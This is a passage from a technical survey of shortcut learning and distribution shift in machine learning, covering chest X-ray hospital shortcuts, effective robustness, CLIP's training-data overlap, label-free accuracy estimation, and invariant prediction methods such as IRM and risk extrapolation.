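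The second is a *statistical skew*, which comes from stopping gradient descent after a finite time. Suppose the stable cue is always right, the shortcut is right with probability p, and both take the values 1 and −1. At the start all examples have the same loss, so the first update raises the shortcut's weight in proportion to 2p − 1. Later updates should make this weight negligible compared with the stable cue's, but by then the errors are small, so progress is slow.

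For a closely related loss, e^(−s) for a "yes" example with score s, the equations have an exact solution. After training time t (the number of updates times the learning rate), the weights are

w_shortcut = ½ ln[(1 + 2pt) / (1 + 2(1 − p)t)],

w_stable = ½ ln[(1 + 2pt)(1 + 2(1 − p)t)].

For p = 0.9, the shortcut's weight settles at about 1.1. The stable cue's weight keeps growing, but only logarithmically, so the shortcut's weight falls slowly relative to it, from 26% of the stable cue's weight at t = 100 to 13% at t = 10,000 and 8% at t = 1,000,000. At t = 100, a shortcut that reversed and became five times as strong in deployment would outweigh the stable cue, even though the stable cue had always been correct.

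To see whether neural networks have the same problem, the researchers made two training sets from the same images. In the first, the shortcut matched the answer in half the images. They made the second by duplicating those images until they outnumbered the rest ten to one. Duplicates do not change the geometry, so any difference in the results had to come from the statistical skew. Networks trained on the second set relied more on the shortcut.

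A cue can also cause errors when it has no obvious link to the answer. In another test, most training photos of cats and dogs had a bluish tint and a few had a greenish one, regardless of the animal. When all the test photos were greenish, accuracy fell by at least 20 points. Nagarajan and colleagues conclude that no single mechanism explains every failure of this kind, and question whether one remedy could be enough.

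### Learning a shortcut and failing because of it

A model can give weight to a shortcut without following it, and following it doesn't always lead to failure. In Li's minimal model, regularised training switches to the shortcut once the shortcut's correlation with the right answer in training (ρ_train) exceeds the stable cue's correlation (γ).

Li shows why by swapping the two weights in any candidate solution. The ridge penalty stays the same, since it depends only on the sum of the squared weights. The training loss of the original solution minus that of the swapped one is

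((ρ_train − γ) / 2) × (w_stable − w_shortcut).

If ρ_train is larger than γ, every solution that favours the stable cue has a higher loss than its mirror image, so it can't be the best one.

Whether the switch does harm depends on ρ_test, the shortcut's correlation in deployment. In Li's simulation, ρ_train was 0.80 and γ was 0.55, which means the stable rule was wrong 22.5% of the time. The shortcut's error in deployment is (1 − ρ_test)/2. This is 15% when ρ_test is 0.70, which is better than the stable rule; 35% when it is 0.30, which is worse than the stable rule but better than guessing; and 65% when it is −0.30, which is worse than guessing.

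In this model, the other cue never overrides a stable cue that is perfectly reliable. This is consistent with the results on starvation and simplicity bias because Li's two cues, unlike most real cues, are equally simple and equally strong, so only their reliability matters.

### X-ray models that recognised the hospital

Medical images contain shortcuts that are strong, simple and easy to overlook. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) studied 158,323 chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, and a network of hospitals in Indiana. They measured performance by *AUC*, the chance that a model scores a random patient with the disease higher than a random patient without it. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

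A model trained to detect pneumonia in images from the NIH and Mount Sinai had an AUC of 0.931 on new patients from the two hospitals together, but 0.815 in Indiana. It scored 0.733 on the NIH patients alone and 0.805 on the Mount Sinai patients alone. The combined score was higher because 34% of the Mount Sinai images were labelled pneumonia, against 1% at the NIH, so recognising the hospital helped to rank patients from both. A rule that ignored the images and ranked patients only by hospital scored 0.861.

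A network trained to recognise the hospital correctly classified more than 99.9% of the images from these two hospitals. One clue was a metal marker that technicians place in the corner of the picture, but most other parts of the image also identified the hospital. Within Mount Sinai, a network could tell emergency patients from ward patients every time. The researchers later discovered that the two departments used scanners from different manufacturers. Pneumonia was also more common on the wards, so even a model built for a single hospital could use the scanner as a shortcut.

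To test whether models exploit such differences, Zech and colleagues assembled training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, with an overall pneumonia rate of 5%. When both hospitals had the same rate, the AUC was 0.739 on new patients from these hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. When the rate was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, which made the shortcut more useful, the AUC rose to 0.899 at the two hospitals but fell to 0.641 in Indiana. The Indiana scores are imprecise because only 39 of the images there showed pneumonia.

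The early COVID-19 detectors had an even stronger shortcut. Developers often took all their positive images from one source and all their negative images from another, so any difference between the sources predicted the disease perfectly. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2020) reproduced this approach with 408 images from COVID-19 patients, mostly from scientific publications and websites, and 112,120 older images from the NIH.

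The resulting model had an AUC of 0.992 on new images from the same sources and 0.76 on images from hospitals around Valencia, Spain. DeGrave and colleagues had hoped that training on the Spanish images would work better, since the positive and negative images came from the same region, but the AUC dropped even more, from 0.995 to 0.70. Neither simpler models nor a stricter definition of a positive case improved the results.

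They then edited the images to find out what the model was using. Replacing the left-right marker in one COVID-19 patient's image with one from a COVID-negative patient's image cut the predicted odds of COVID-19 by a factor of about 280. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top of the image raised the predicted odds.

Some shortcuts, such as the patient's position, worked in both collections. Part of the 0.76 may therefore also be accidental generalisation, which a test at an outside hospital would not reveal. Careful data collection can remove some of these cues. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) found telltale differences in sharpness and contrast in a popular COVID-19 collection assembled by computer scientists, but not in three collections curated by medical professionals.

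### Pretrained models and other training objectives

Most of this evidence is from 2018 to 2020. Current models usually train on very broad data first, so they may already represent the stable cue well when they start learning a particular task. Recent experiments suggest this does not stop them from picking up shortcuts.

In *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026), Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues kept a pretrained language model fixed and trained only a final layer to classify book reviews, news articles and film plots. They planted shortcuts in the texts, for example by inserting certain tokens before common words. In all nine set-ups, ordinary training did 7 to 58 points worse than a method designed to find stable relations when the shortcuts reversed. In some set-ups, the researchers had also made a fifth of the training labels wrong, which favours learning the shortcut.

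*Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) describes a model trained on restaurant reviews, filtered so that every positive review mentioned the ambiance and no negative review did. Judging the sentiment and checking for a mention of ambiance fit these data equally well, and the model learned to predict "positive" whenever a review mentioned ambiance.

Larger models also rely on coincidental cues. *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested LLaVA-1.6, a 7-billion-parameter model that answers questions about images, on images that showed an object's usual surroundings, or other cues to it, but not the object. The model reported the missing object in 56% to 65% of cases, and further training aimed at this fault reduced the rate to 12% to 23%. The test shows that the model relies on context, but not which part of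 its training is responsible. *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025) reports that shortcut-like associations in training text lead language models to make confident errors, and that these errors persist as the models grow.

Replacing the usual training objective does not necessarily help either. In *On the Limits of Maximal Coding Rate Reduction for Out-of-Distribution Generalisation*, Zhou, Bi and colleagues (2026) examined an objective that rewards a network for keeping the classes apart in its internal representation. They trained an image network from scratch on photos in which 95% of waterbirds appeared over water and 95% of landbirds over land. The network correctly classified only 11% of waterbirds over land. They also proved that a representation based only on the background can reach the best possible value of the objective, even when a stable cue that predicts the class perfectly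 is available.

### Why not simply remove the bias?

Researchers originally proposed simplicity bias to explain why neural networks work so well. A large network can fit even random labels, so fitting the training data is no reason by itself to expect success on new data. The usual explanation for that success is that gradient descent finds simple rules first, and simple rules tend to generalise. The bias may also protect a network from the red-pixel problem, since "cat" is a simpler rule than "cat XOR pixel colour". Pezeshki and colleagues similarly argue that, if the strongest features remain reliable, starvation protects the network from fitting noise by making it ignore the weaker ones.

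A learner without simplicity bias would need another way to rule out strange hypotheses. But the bias helps only if the simplest cue in the training data is also reliable in deployment. That depends on where the data come from. In a hospital's X-ray archive, for example, a metal marker is a much simpler cue than the signs of an infected lung. Simplicity bias can do harm even without shortcuts. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) found that it can widen the gap in accuracy between two groups when one group is harder to learn, even if the training data contain equal numbers of both.

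A more modest aim is to make the network learn other cues besides the simplest one. Pezeshki and colleagues discuss a chess book in which a red arrow marks the best move in every position. A network that learns to follow the arrows has no errors left to learn from, so it never learns chess. In their view, learning the arrows is harmful only because it keeps the network from learning chess.

The researchers tested their penalty, which discourages large scores, by training a network to tell low digits from high ones. Colour predicted the label better than shape did in training, but usually pointed to the wrong answer in the test. The network classified 24% of the test images correctly after ordinary training and 68% after training with the penalty. The network trained with the penalty had also learned the colour cue, but colour had less influence on its scores, so the digit's shape could determine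 the answer. But the researchers used the test conditions to choose the strength of the penalty, so the method still depended on information from deployment.

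## Does a good score on new data show robustness, or overlap with the training data?

A model can score well on shifted data because it copes with the shift, because it is better at the task in general, or because its training data already contained examples like those in the test. Since 2020, researchers have had a standard way to account for general skill. Overlap with the training data is harder to detect, and for several years it made CLIP, an influential image model, look much more robust than it was.

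### Effective robustness

In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020), Taori, Dave and colleagues compare two imaginary models. One scores 80% on the standard test and 75% on shifted data. The other scores 90% and 76%. The second model is slightly more accurate under the shift, but it loses 14 points where the first loses 5. To compare them fairly, we need to know how an ordinary model with the same standard accuracy would do on the shifted data. *Effective robustness* is accuracy beyond that baseline:

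effective robustness of f = A_Q(f) − β(A_P(f)),

where A_P(f) is the model's accuracy on the standard test, A_Q(f) is its accuracy on the shifted test, and β gives the accuracy that we would expect on the shifted test from the standard one.

To estimate β, Taori and colleagues tested 78 ordinary models trained on ImageNet, a collection of over a million labelled photos in 1,000 categories. They plotted each model as a dot, with its accuracy on ImageNet's own test set on the horizontal axis and its accuracy on ImageNetV2, a newer test set whose makers copied the original procedure as closely as they could, on the vertical axis. Every dot lay below the diagonal, so every model did worse on the new photos, although people do about equally well on both sets. The dots fell almost perfectly on a line.

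The line is straight only on axes stretched to leave more room near 100%. A common choice is the *probit* scale, the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution Φ, which maps 50% to 0, 84% to 1 and 98% to 2. Suppose the line passes through 0 with a slope of 0.7. A standard accuracy of 80% is at 0.84 on the horizontal axis, so the line predicts 0.7 × 0.84 = 0.59 on the vertical axis, or an accuracy of 72.2%. For a standard accuracy of 90%, it predicts 81.5%. The model that scored 75% on shifted data is therefore 2.8 points above the line, and the one that scored 76% is 5.5 points below it.

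Taori and colleagues also tested 86 models whose developers had tried to make them more robust. Most of the techniques the developers used gave no effective robustness to natural shifts, and success on artificial changes such as noise and blur at best weakly predicted success on natural ones. The main exception was training on larger and more varied data. One network trained on a billion Instagram images was 1.5 points above the line, but another trained on 300 million images from Google was 0.2 points below it.

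A model can be above the line without being useful. Networks trained to resist small image changes designed to cause errors had 6.7 points of effective robustness on a test with video frames, but their accuracy on that test was on average 8.5 points lower than that of comparable networks without this training.

### Why the dots fall on a line

This pattern, which researchers call *accuracy on the line*, holds well beyond ImageNet. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained and tested more than 3,000 models, including older types such as nearest-neighbour classifiers. For 1,060 models trained on CIFAR-10, a popular set of small photos, the line explained 99.7% of the variation in accuracy on a newer version of the test. For satellite images from later years, it explained 98.4%. More training time, or more data from the same source, moved a model along the line but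 not off it. The bound from domain adaptation theory does not predict this pattern, because the bound only limits how far the two accuracies can differ.

Miller and colleagues offer a simple model of how such a line could arise. The examples of each class form a round cloud of points, one centred on μ and the other on −μ, with spread σ. The shift multiplies μ by α and the spread by γ, and also adds a displacement of size β in a random direction. (This β is a length, not the baseline above.) The accuracy of a linear classifier, on the probit scale, is the distance from a cloud's centre to the decision boundary, divided by the spread. The shift therefore multiplies it by α/γ, whichever linear classifier we choose. The random displacement adds an error that, with probability at least 1 − δ, is no larger than

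(β / (γσ)) · √(2 log(2/δ) / d),

where d is the number of dimensions. This error vanishes as d grows, because in a space with many dimensions a random direction is almost perpendicular to any direction chosen in advance.

The argument holds only if the direction of the shift is independent of the models. The line can disappear if an adversary who knows the models picks the direction. It could also disappear without an adversary if a shortcut reverses, because the data then change in the direction the models rely on.

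Miller and colleagues also found exceptions. In Camelyon17, a data set of tissue samples, models had to detect tumours at a hospital that had contributed no training data. Models that were 95% accurate at the training hospitals scored between about 50%, no better than guessing, and 95% at the new one. Averaging each model's results over ten training runs did not remove the spread. The hospitals differed mainly in how they stained and photographed the tissue.

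### Tests without a harmful shortcut

Many researchers took accuracy on the line as evidence that harmful shortcuts are rare in practice. If models relied on such shortcuts, those that score better in training conditions should often score worse elsewhere. In the two-cue example, the shortcut rule beats the stable rule in training but does worse in deployment, so a line through their two dots slopes downwards.

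*Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues, 2025) explains the upward slope differently. It derives the conditions under which a shift reveals that a model relies on shortcuts, and shows that accuracy on the line disappears when those conditions hold. A benchmark that shows the line is therefore misspecified as a test of robustness to shortcuts, because its shift does not make shortcuts harmful. Most of the leading benchmarks audited in the paper showed the line. This may also help explain why *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) found that carefully implemented ordinary training did as well as methods designed for new conditions.

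Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) uses a model that detects collapsed lungs to illustrate the problem. Many X-rays that showed the condition also showed a chest tube, which doctors insert as treatment after the diagnosis. A model that relies on the tube could do well at a second hospital if most of its X-rays also come from treated patients. But it would miss patients who don't yet have a tube, who are the ones who need the diagnosis. Salaudeen and his co-authors recommend building tests around events that naturally disrupt these associations, such as a pandemic.

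If natural shifts mostly preserve the line, harmful reversals may be rare. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested this within individual benchmarks in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*. For each benchmark, they trained hundreds or thousands of models and recorded which shifted examples each model got right. They then searched for large subsets of these examples on which models with higher standard accuracy did worse.

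Across models, the correlation between accuracy on standard test data and accuracy on 71,433 chest X-rays from a new hospital system was 0.86. On a subset of 55,000 of those X-rays it was −0.60, so the other 16,433 were enough to make the overall trend positive. Models that did better overall did worse on patients with certain conditions, including an enlargement of the central part of the chest. In a set of wildlife photos, the subset with the reversed trend contained partly hidden animals and infrared images. The remaining photos looked more like the training data, with bobcats photographed in daylight at the centre of the picture.

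These subsets varied widely in size, covering about half of the online comments in a toxicity detection test but only 6% of the images in a test on sketches. To make sure the trends were not an artefact of the search, Salaudeen and colleagues used some models to choose the examples and others to measure the correlation. Random subsets kept the positive trend, and the examples that models most often got wrong showed almost no trend, so difficulty alone does not explain the reversal.

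The researchers searched for reversals, so the size of a subset is not an estimate of how often a hospital will see that mix of patients. But the result shows that a positive overall trend can hide a large group for whom the model with higher standard accuracy does worse. Developers often choose the model with the highest standard accuracy. Teney and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, warn that when standard accuracy and accuracy on shifted data conflict, this practice necessarily misses the models that do best on shifted data.

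### CLIP and its training data

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, appeared to be a large exception to the line. It learned to match images with captions using 400 million pairs from the web. It can classify a new image by comparing it with a short description of each category, without any training on the task. CLIP got 63% of ImageNet's test photos right and 42% of ImageNet-Sketch, which contains sketches of the same categories. It got 69% on ImageNet-R, a set of *renditions* such as paintings and cartoons. A model trained on ImageNet that gets 68% of the photos right would get only about 14% of the sketches.

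In 2022, Alex Fang and co-authors traced this advantage to the distribution of the training images. The number of images, the use of captions and the training objective mattered little. Models trained on the same data had similar effective robustness even if their objectives or architectures differed. This left open whether varied photos had taught CLIP features that also work for drawings, or whether CLIP had seen many drawings in training.

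Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, tested whether CLIP generalises well mainly because its training data contains images very similar to the test set. They used LAION, a public collection of images and captions from the web. About 3.1% of the ImageNet-Sketch images had near-duplicates in LAION, while 0.04% had them in ImageNet's training set. CLIP correctly classified up to 69% of the sketches with duplicates in the training data, but 35% of those without similar counterparts.

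For each test sketch, the researchers found the most similar image in ImageNet's training set, then removed every LAION image, duplicate or not, that was more similar to the sketch than that image was. This removed 8.3 million of about 201 million images. A new CLIP model trained from scratch on the rest got 44.8% of the sketches right, compared with 50.2% for a model trained without the removal. The new model got 68% of ImageNet's photos right, so it was still about 30 points above the line. Images very similar to the test set could therefore explain only a small part of CLIP's advantage.

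However, this experiment addressed only *sample contamination*, in which the training data contain copies or close relatives of test images. *Domain contamination* means that the training data contain the same kind of image as the test, even if the content differs. If the test includes a sketch of a dog, removing similar sketches from the training data still leaves sketches of cats and chairs. Mayilvahanan and colleagues acknowledged this limit and said that removing a whole domain would require a nearly perfect classifier and a clear definition of a sketch.

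### LAION-Natural

A year later, several of the same researchers built such a classifier for *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024). They labelled 19,000 random LAION images by hand as natural, rendition or ambiguous. Images with fine, realistic texture counted as natural, those with flat or simplified texture as renditions, and collages and other mixtures as ambiguous. They trained classifiers on 13,000 of these images and used the rest to choose and test them.

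They set a strict threshold, so that 98% of the images the classifier labelled natural were natural, as measured on the images used for choosing the classifier. At that threshold, it missed more than half of the natural images. From a version of LAION with 200 million images, it selected 57 million as natural, which they called LAION-Natural. A second classifier selected 16 million renditions. Using the classifiers, they also found that the 2023 experiment had left at least 11 million renditions in the training data.

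The test sets also needed cleaning, because at least 5% of the images in several popular ones came from the wrong domain, such as natural photos in a test of renditions. The researchers removed these images, then trained CLIP from scratch on LAION-Natural and on other training sets of the same size. The table shows average accuracy on the cleaned tests.

| 57 million training images | Accuracy on natural images | Accuracy on renditions |
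|---|---|---|
| Natural images only (LAION-Natural) | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Random sample of LAION | 37.0% | 39.6% |
| 44 million natural, 13 million renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| 41 million natural, 16 million renditions | 38.6% | 42.1% |

Training without renditions cut accuracy on renditions by more than half but didn't reduce accuracy on natural images. Replacing some of the natural images with renditions restored CLIP's accuracy on renditions. On most rendition tests, the natural-only model was roughly 0.4 times as accurate as a model trained on a random sample, and this ratio stayed about the same for training sets from 4 million to 57 million images. The researchers therefore expect the result to hold for larger training sets, though they did not test any. Tests of language models face a similar problem because the models are trained on so much of the web.

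Cleaning the tests also lowered the natural-only model's score on renditions, from 22.0% to 17.8%. Even 17.8% may be slightly too high, because in a separate set of labelled images, only 95% of the images the classifier called natural actually were. At that rate, nearly 3 million of the 57 million training images would not be natural.

### What CLIP still learns from photos

An accuracy of 17.8% is far above chance on tests with hundreds of categories, so CLIP learns something from photos that helps with drawings. Training on web photos also gave it robustness to other photos. On three tests with new photos, including some with unusual viewpoints, the natural-only model had about as much effective robustness as models trained on ordinary LAION data.

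A model can also do well on renditions after training on relatively few of them. The random sample contained an estimated 8% to 14% renditions, but the model trained on it did almost as well on renditions as the one whose training set contained 23%. The random sample also had many ambiguous images, which may have helped. In another experiment, the researchers added renditions to training sets of natural images of different sizes. The more natural images a model had, the fewer renditions it needed to reach a given accuracy. This resembles the difference between rare and missing inputs in domain adaptation theory.

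The two CLIP experiments are compatible. Even without close matches to the test sketches in its training data, CLIP could learn what sketches look like from other drawings and what dogs look like from photos. It may have combined the two to recognise a sketch of a dog. The 2023 paper raised this possibility but did not test it.

CLIP's 42% score on sketches is also useful to anyone who wants to classify sketches, and if they have checked that the training data contain many sketches, their success is not accidental. The mistake was to treat the score as evidence that CLIP would work on a style absent from its training data.

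### Predicting accuracy without labels

Developers often have many inputs from new conditions but no correct answers for them. Several methods estimate a model's accuracy on such data. One of them, *average thresholded confidence* (ATC), uses the model's confidence in its answers. If the model is right on 90% of a labelled validation set, ATC finds the confidence level that the model exceeds on 90% of those examples. If the model exceeds that level on 75% of the new inputs, ATC predicts 75% accuracy.

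The *agreement* method measures how often two different models give the same answer, which requires no labels. This rate often follows nearly the same line as accuracy does. *Neighbourhood invariance* checks whether a model's answer stays the same when an image changes slightly. COTT compares a model's answers on new data with the mix of correct labels in the validation set.

Yu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ODP-Bench*, tested ten methods on 29 shifted data sets, using 1,444 trained models. They measured how well each method ranked the models by accuracy, and counted a method as effective on a data set if its rank correlation was above 0.7. A correlation of 1 means a perfect ranking, and a negative one means the method tends to rank worse models higher. The table shows results for the four best methods overall.

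| Shifted test | ATC | Agreement | Neighbourhood invariance | COTT | Effective methods, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small photos with artificial noise, blur and so on | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.99 | 9 |
| ImageNetV2 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.99 | 5 |
| Tumours at a new hospital (Camelyon17) | 0.30 | −0.64 | −0.51 | 0.67 | 2 |
| Hair colour, tested on blond men | 0.39 | 0.16 | 0.03 | −0.83 | 0 |
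| Chest X-rays, tested on women who are ill | 0.05 | −0.53 | −0.79 | −0.85 | 1 |

Earlier work had relied heavily on artificial corruptions, where most methods do well, and had often compared only models with the same architecture, which is easier. The methods can handle some natural shifts, and nine of the ten were effective on a data set with varied backgrounds. They did worst on the three tests where a strong shortcut fails. Yu and colleagues suggest this is because models can be confidently wrong on these tests. A network that has learned to associate blond hair with women may predict with high confidence that a blond man is not blond, so a method that relies on that confidence will overestimate the network's accuracy.

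To check whether testing on a single subgroup was the problem, they tested one category of object at a time from a set of photos, paintings, cartoons and sketches. These subgroups had no strong shortcut, and the five methods they tried had average correlations between 0.64 and 0.79. The shortcut therefore seems to be a major cause of the failures.

Better methods may score higher on these tests, but no method can work for every shift. In the red-pixel example, a network that has learned "cat" has a deployment accuracy of either 100% or 0%, depending on which rule is correct, and unlabelled photos are not enough to tell which rule that is.

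Developers can avoid this problem by labelling even a small number of inputs from the new conditions. If they label 100 randomly chosen inputs, the model's accuracy on them will usually be within 10 points of its true accuracy under those conditions, whatever cues it uses. But they would need to sample rare groups separately, because a random sample of 100 would contain only about one blond man if blond men were as rare as in the celebrity training photos.

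## Can a learner find relations that stay the same across environments?

Developers usually have to train a model before they can get labels from the conditions in which people will use it. But they may have labelled data from several environments, such as three hospitals. As the two-cue example showed, pooling such data hides the only sign that a shortcut is unstable. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues point out in *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019) that the common practice of shuffling examples before training destroys the same information. The methods in this section keep the environments separate and look for *invariant relations*, relations between inputs and correct output that stay the same across the environments considered.

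### Why causes should be more stable than effects

Suppose we want to predict the level of a river (Y) from the rainfall upstream (X1) and the depth of water in nearby cellars (X2). Rain raises the river, and the river seeps into the cellars, so both features help with prediction. But if householders install pumps, the depth of water in the cellars stops following the river, while rain raises the river as before. Likewise, a burst pipe can flood a cellar without raising the river. The relation between rain and river changes only if something alters how the river responds to rain, such as a new dam.

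Arjovsky and colleagues use an example with this structure. Each variable is a deviation from its average, and "noise" stands for all other influences:

X1 = noise with variance v,

Y = X1 + noise with variance v,

X2 = Y + noise with variance 1.

The variance v depends on the environment. Suppose there are two valleys, with v = 1 in one and v = 4 in the other. A regression in each valley finds the coefficients that give the lowest average squared error.

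| Features used | Coefficients | Valley with v = 1 | Valley with v = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Cellars | v / (v + ½) | 2/3 | 8/9 |
| Rain and cellars | 1 / (v + 1) and v / (v + 1) | 1/2 and 1/2 | 1/5 and 4/5 |

Only the first row is the same in both valleys. The cellars' coefficient changes because a cellar predicts the river better when the river's movements are large compared with the noise in the cellars.

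ERM on equal amounts of data from both valleys gives rain a weight of 2/7 and the cellars a weight of 5/7. Using the cellars reduces error in both training valleys: this pooled rule has an average squared error of 0.59 in the first and 0.84 in the second, while the rule that uses only rain has errors of 1 and 4. But in a calmer valley with v = 0.1, the pooled rule has an error of 0.52 and the rain rule 0.1. A burst pipe that raises the cellar reading by 10 also raises the pooled rule's forecast by about 7, and worse flooding would raise it further without limit. Arjovsky and colleagues note that the rain rule is the only one here whose error stays bounded under every change to the rain or the cellars.

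### Invariant causal prediction

*Causal inference using invariant prediction* (Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen, 2015) turned this idea into a statistical procedure. For every possible set of features, the procedure tests whether the regression of Y on those features has the same coefficients and the same distribution of leftover noise in every environment. It then reports only the features that belong to every set that passes.

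For example, suppose rainfall has a variance of 1 in one valley and 4 in the other, and all other noise has a variance of 1 in both.

| Features used | First valley | Second valley | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | River level has variance 2 | River level has variance 5 | Fails |
| Rain | Coefficient 1 | Coefficient 1 | Passes |
| Cellars | Coefficient 0.67 | Coefficient 0.83 | Fails |
| Rain and cellars | Coefficients 0.5 and 0.5 | Coefficients 0.5 and 0.5 | Passes |

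Two sets pass, and the only feature they share is rain, so the procedure reports rain.

If each test wrongly rejects a truly invariant set at most 5% of the time, then with a probability of at least 95% every feature in the report is a direct cause of Y. This holds because the set of direct causes is invariant, so it passes at least 95% of the time, and when it passes, the features shared by all passing sets must belong to it. The method doesn't require knowing what changed between the environments or which variables the changes affected. But the guarantee allows an empty report, which is the normal result with only one environment. The number of sets to test also doubles with each added feature, and exceeds a billion at 30 features.

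The guarantee assumes that Y responds to its causes in the same way, and with the same noise, in every environment, though anything else may differ. Developers can also split a single data set into environments, for example by season, as long as Y does not influence the variable they use for the split. Splitting the records by river level would break its relation to rain.

Sets other than the direct causes can also be invariant. Patel (2026) proves in *What Environment Invariance Identifies* that, under two conditions, the invariant sets are exactly those that contain every direct cause of Y and none of its effects. The first condition is that the environments differ in ways that expose the effects. In the table, rain and cellars pass together because nothing changed how the cellars respond to the river. If the cellar noise also had a variance of 4 in the second valley, the coefficients there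 would be 0.8 and 0.2, and the pair would fail. The second condition is that the environments expose every cause. If the valleys differed only in their cellars, the river level would have the same distribution in both, so the empty set would pass and the procedure would return no causes.

The 95% guarantee requires a valid test, which may be hard to get in practice. Patel tried two natural test designs that should have rejected an invariant set 5% of the time, but one rejected such sets 49% of the time and the other always did. A third design was better but still rejected them too often.

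### Invariant risk minimisation

Invariant causal prediction requires the noise to be the same in every environment, so it rejects the rain rule in the original example, where the noise in the river differs between the valleys. It also needs a list of meaningful features, but a photograph provides only pixels. Arjovsky and colleagues designed *invariant risk minimisation* (IRM) to remove both restrictions.

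IRM splits a model into two parts. A *representation* Φ turns the input into features, and a final predictor w turns those features into an answer. Training looks for the pair with the lowest total error among pairs that satisfy a condition:

minimise Σ_e R_e(w ∘ Φ) over Φ and w, where w minimises R_e(w′ ∘ Φ) over all w′ in every training environment e.

R_e is the error in environment e. The condition requires a single final predictor w to be the best possible in every environment. If Φ passes both rain and cellars to w, the best weights are 1/2 and 1/2 in one valley and 1/5 and 4/5 in the other, so no single w is best in both. If Φ passes only rain, a weight of 1 is best in both valleys.

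This is a two-level problem, because checking a candidate Φ means solving a separate minimisation in each environment. The practical version, IRMv1, replaces the condition with a penalty. It multiplies all of a model's outputs by a scale factor s and measures how fast the error in each environment changes as s moves away from 1:

minimise Σ_e [ R_e(f) + λ · (dR_e(s · f)/ds at s = 1)² ].

If f is already the best in an environment, rescaling cannot reduce its error and the derivative is zero. For the pooled river rule, the derivative is 0.61 in the first valley and −0.61 in the second. Smaller forecasts would reduce the error in the first valley, and larger ones in the second. ERM adds the two derivatives, gets zero and stops. IRMv1 squares them first, so they can't cancel. Among rules that add weighted amounts of rain and cellar water, only the rain rule and the rule that always predicts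 the average have no penalty in either valley. The rain rule has the lower error, so IRMv1 approaches it as λ grows.

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) is meant for environments in which the average outcome, given its direct causes, stays the same. The noise in the outcome may vary within limits, and everything else may change freely. The method would still fail if, for example, a dam changed the average outcome for the same direct causes.

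### Risk extrapolation

*Risk extrapolation*, which Krueger and co-authors published in 2021, compares the errors themselves. Its usual form, V-REx, minimises

Σ_e R_e(f) + β · Variance of the errors R_e(f) across environments.

As Zhao explains, the variance term discourages models that do well in one environment by failing in another. The shortcut in the earlier example is right 99% of the time at one site and 81% at the other, so its error rates add up to 0.20 and have a variance of 0.0081. A stable cue that is right 80% of the time at both sites has error rates that add up to 0.40, with no variance. The stable cue therefore has the lower V-REx loss once β exceeds about 25.

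V-REx is simpler than IRM, and *Invariant Gradient Alignment for Robust Reasoning Distillation* (Cheng et al., 2026) describes it as more stable in practice. But it assumes that a good rule makes equally large errors in every environment. In the river example, the rain rule's errors are 1 and 4, because the second river is harder to predict. The only weighted rule with equal errors in both valleys gives the cellars a weight of 1 and ignores the rain. With a large β, V-REx therefore relies on the cellars, which is the wrong feature. V-REx suits shifts that change the shortcut's reliability but leave the task equally difficult.

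### How many environments are enough?

Two valleys were enough in the river example because it had only one unstable feature. Arjovsky and colleagues prove a general result for linear models with d inputs and a representation that keeps r independent combinations of them. If the outcome has a stable linear relation to some hidden cause, and there are more than d − r + d/r sufficiently different training environments, then a predictor that is invariant across those environments is invariant everywhere. With 100 inputs and r = 50, that means more than 52 environments. They call the result pessimistic because two or three environments were often enough in their experiments. They did not manage to prove a version for non-linear models.

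Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, showed that in a linear model, IRM reliably finds the invariant predictor when the environments outnumber the independent shortcuts. With fewer environments, some combination of shortcuts can satisfy IRM's condition in all of them and have a lower error than the invariant predictor.

Suppose that two markers in an X-ray have nothing to do with disease. In hospital A, sick patients average 1 on the first marker and 3 on the second, and healthy patients average −1 and −3. In hospital B, the averages are 3 and 1 for sick patients and −3 and −1 for healthy ones. The noise is the same in both hospitals. Each marker's averages change between hospitals, but the sum of the two markers averages 4 for sick patients and −4 for healthy patients in both, so the sum looks invariant. A third hospital where sick patients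 average 1 on each marker would show that it isn't, because the sum would average 2 for them. An image classifier may have access to hundreds of shortcuts, and few developers have data from that many environments.

For non-linear models, Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that behaves like the invariant one on nearly all training inputs, and so has almost no penalty, but behaves like ordinary ERM on inputs far from the training data. Like the rule "cat XOR pixel colour", it does what we want until the inputs differ too much from the training data. IRM therefore needs deployment inputs to be fairly similar to training inputs, which is the assumption it was supposed to relax.

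Another problem comes from the practical penalty. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, showed that IRMv1 can prefer a predictor that uses a shortcut, even with unlimited data and in problems very similar to those that motivated IRM. Let the stable cue be right 90% of the time everywhere, and let the shortcut be right 80% of the time at one site and 75% at the other. Both cues and the answer take the values 1 and −1, and the loss is the squared error. The rule

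0.625 × stable cue + 0.331 × shortcut

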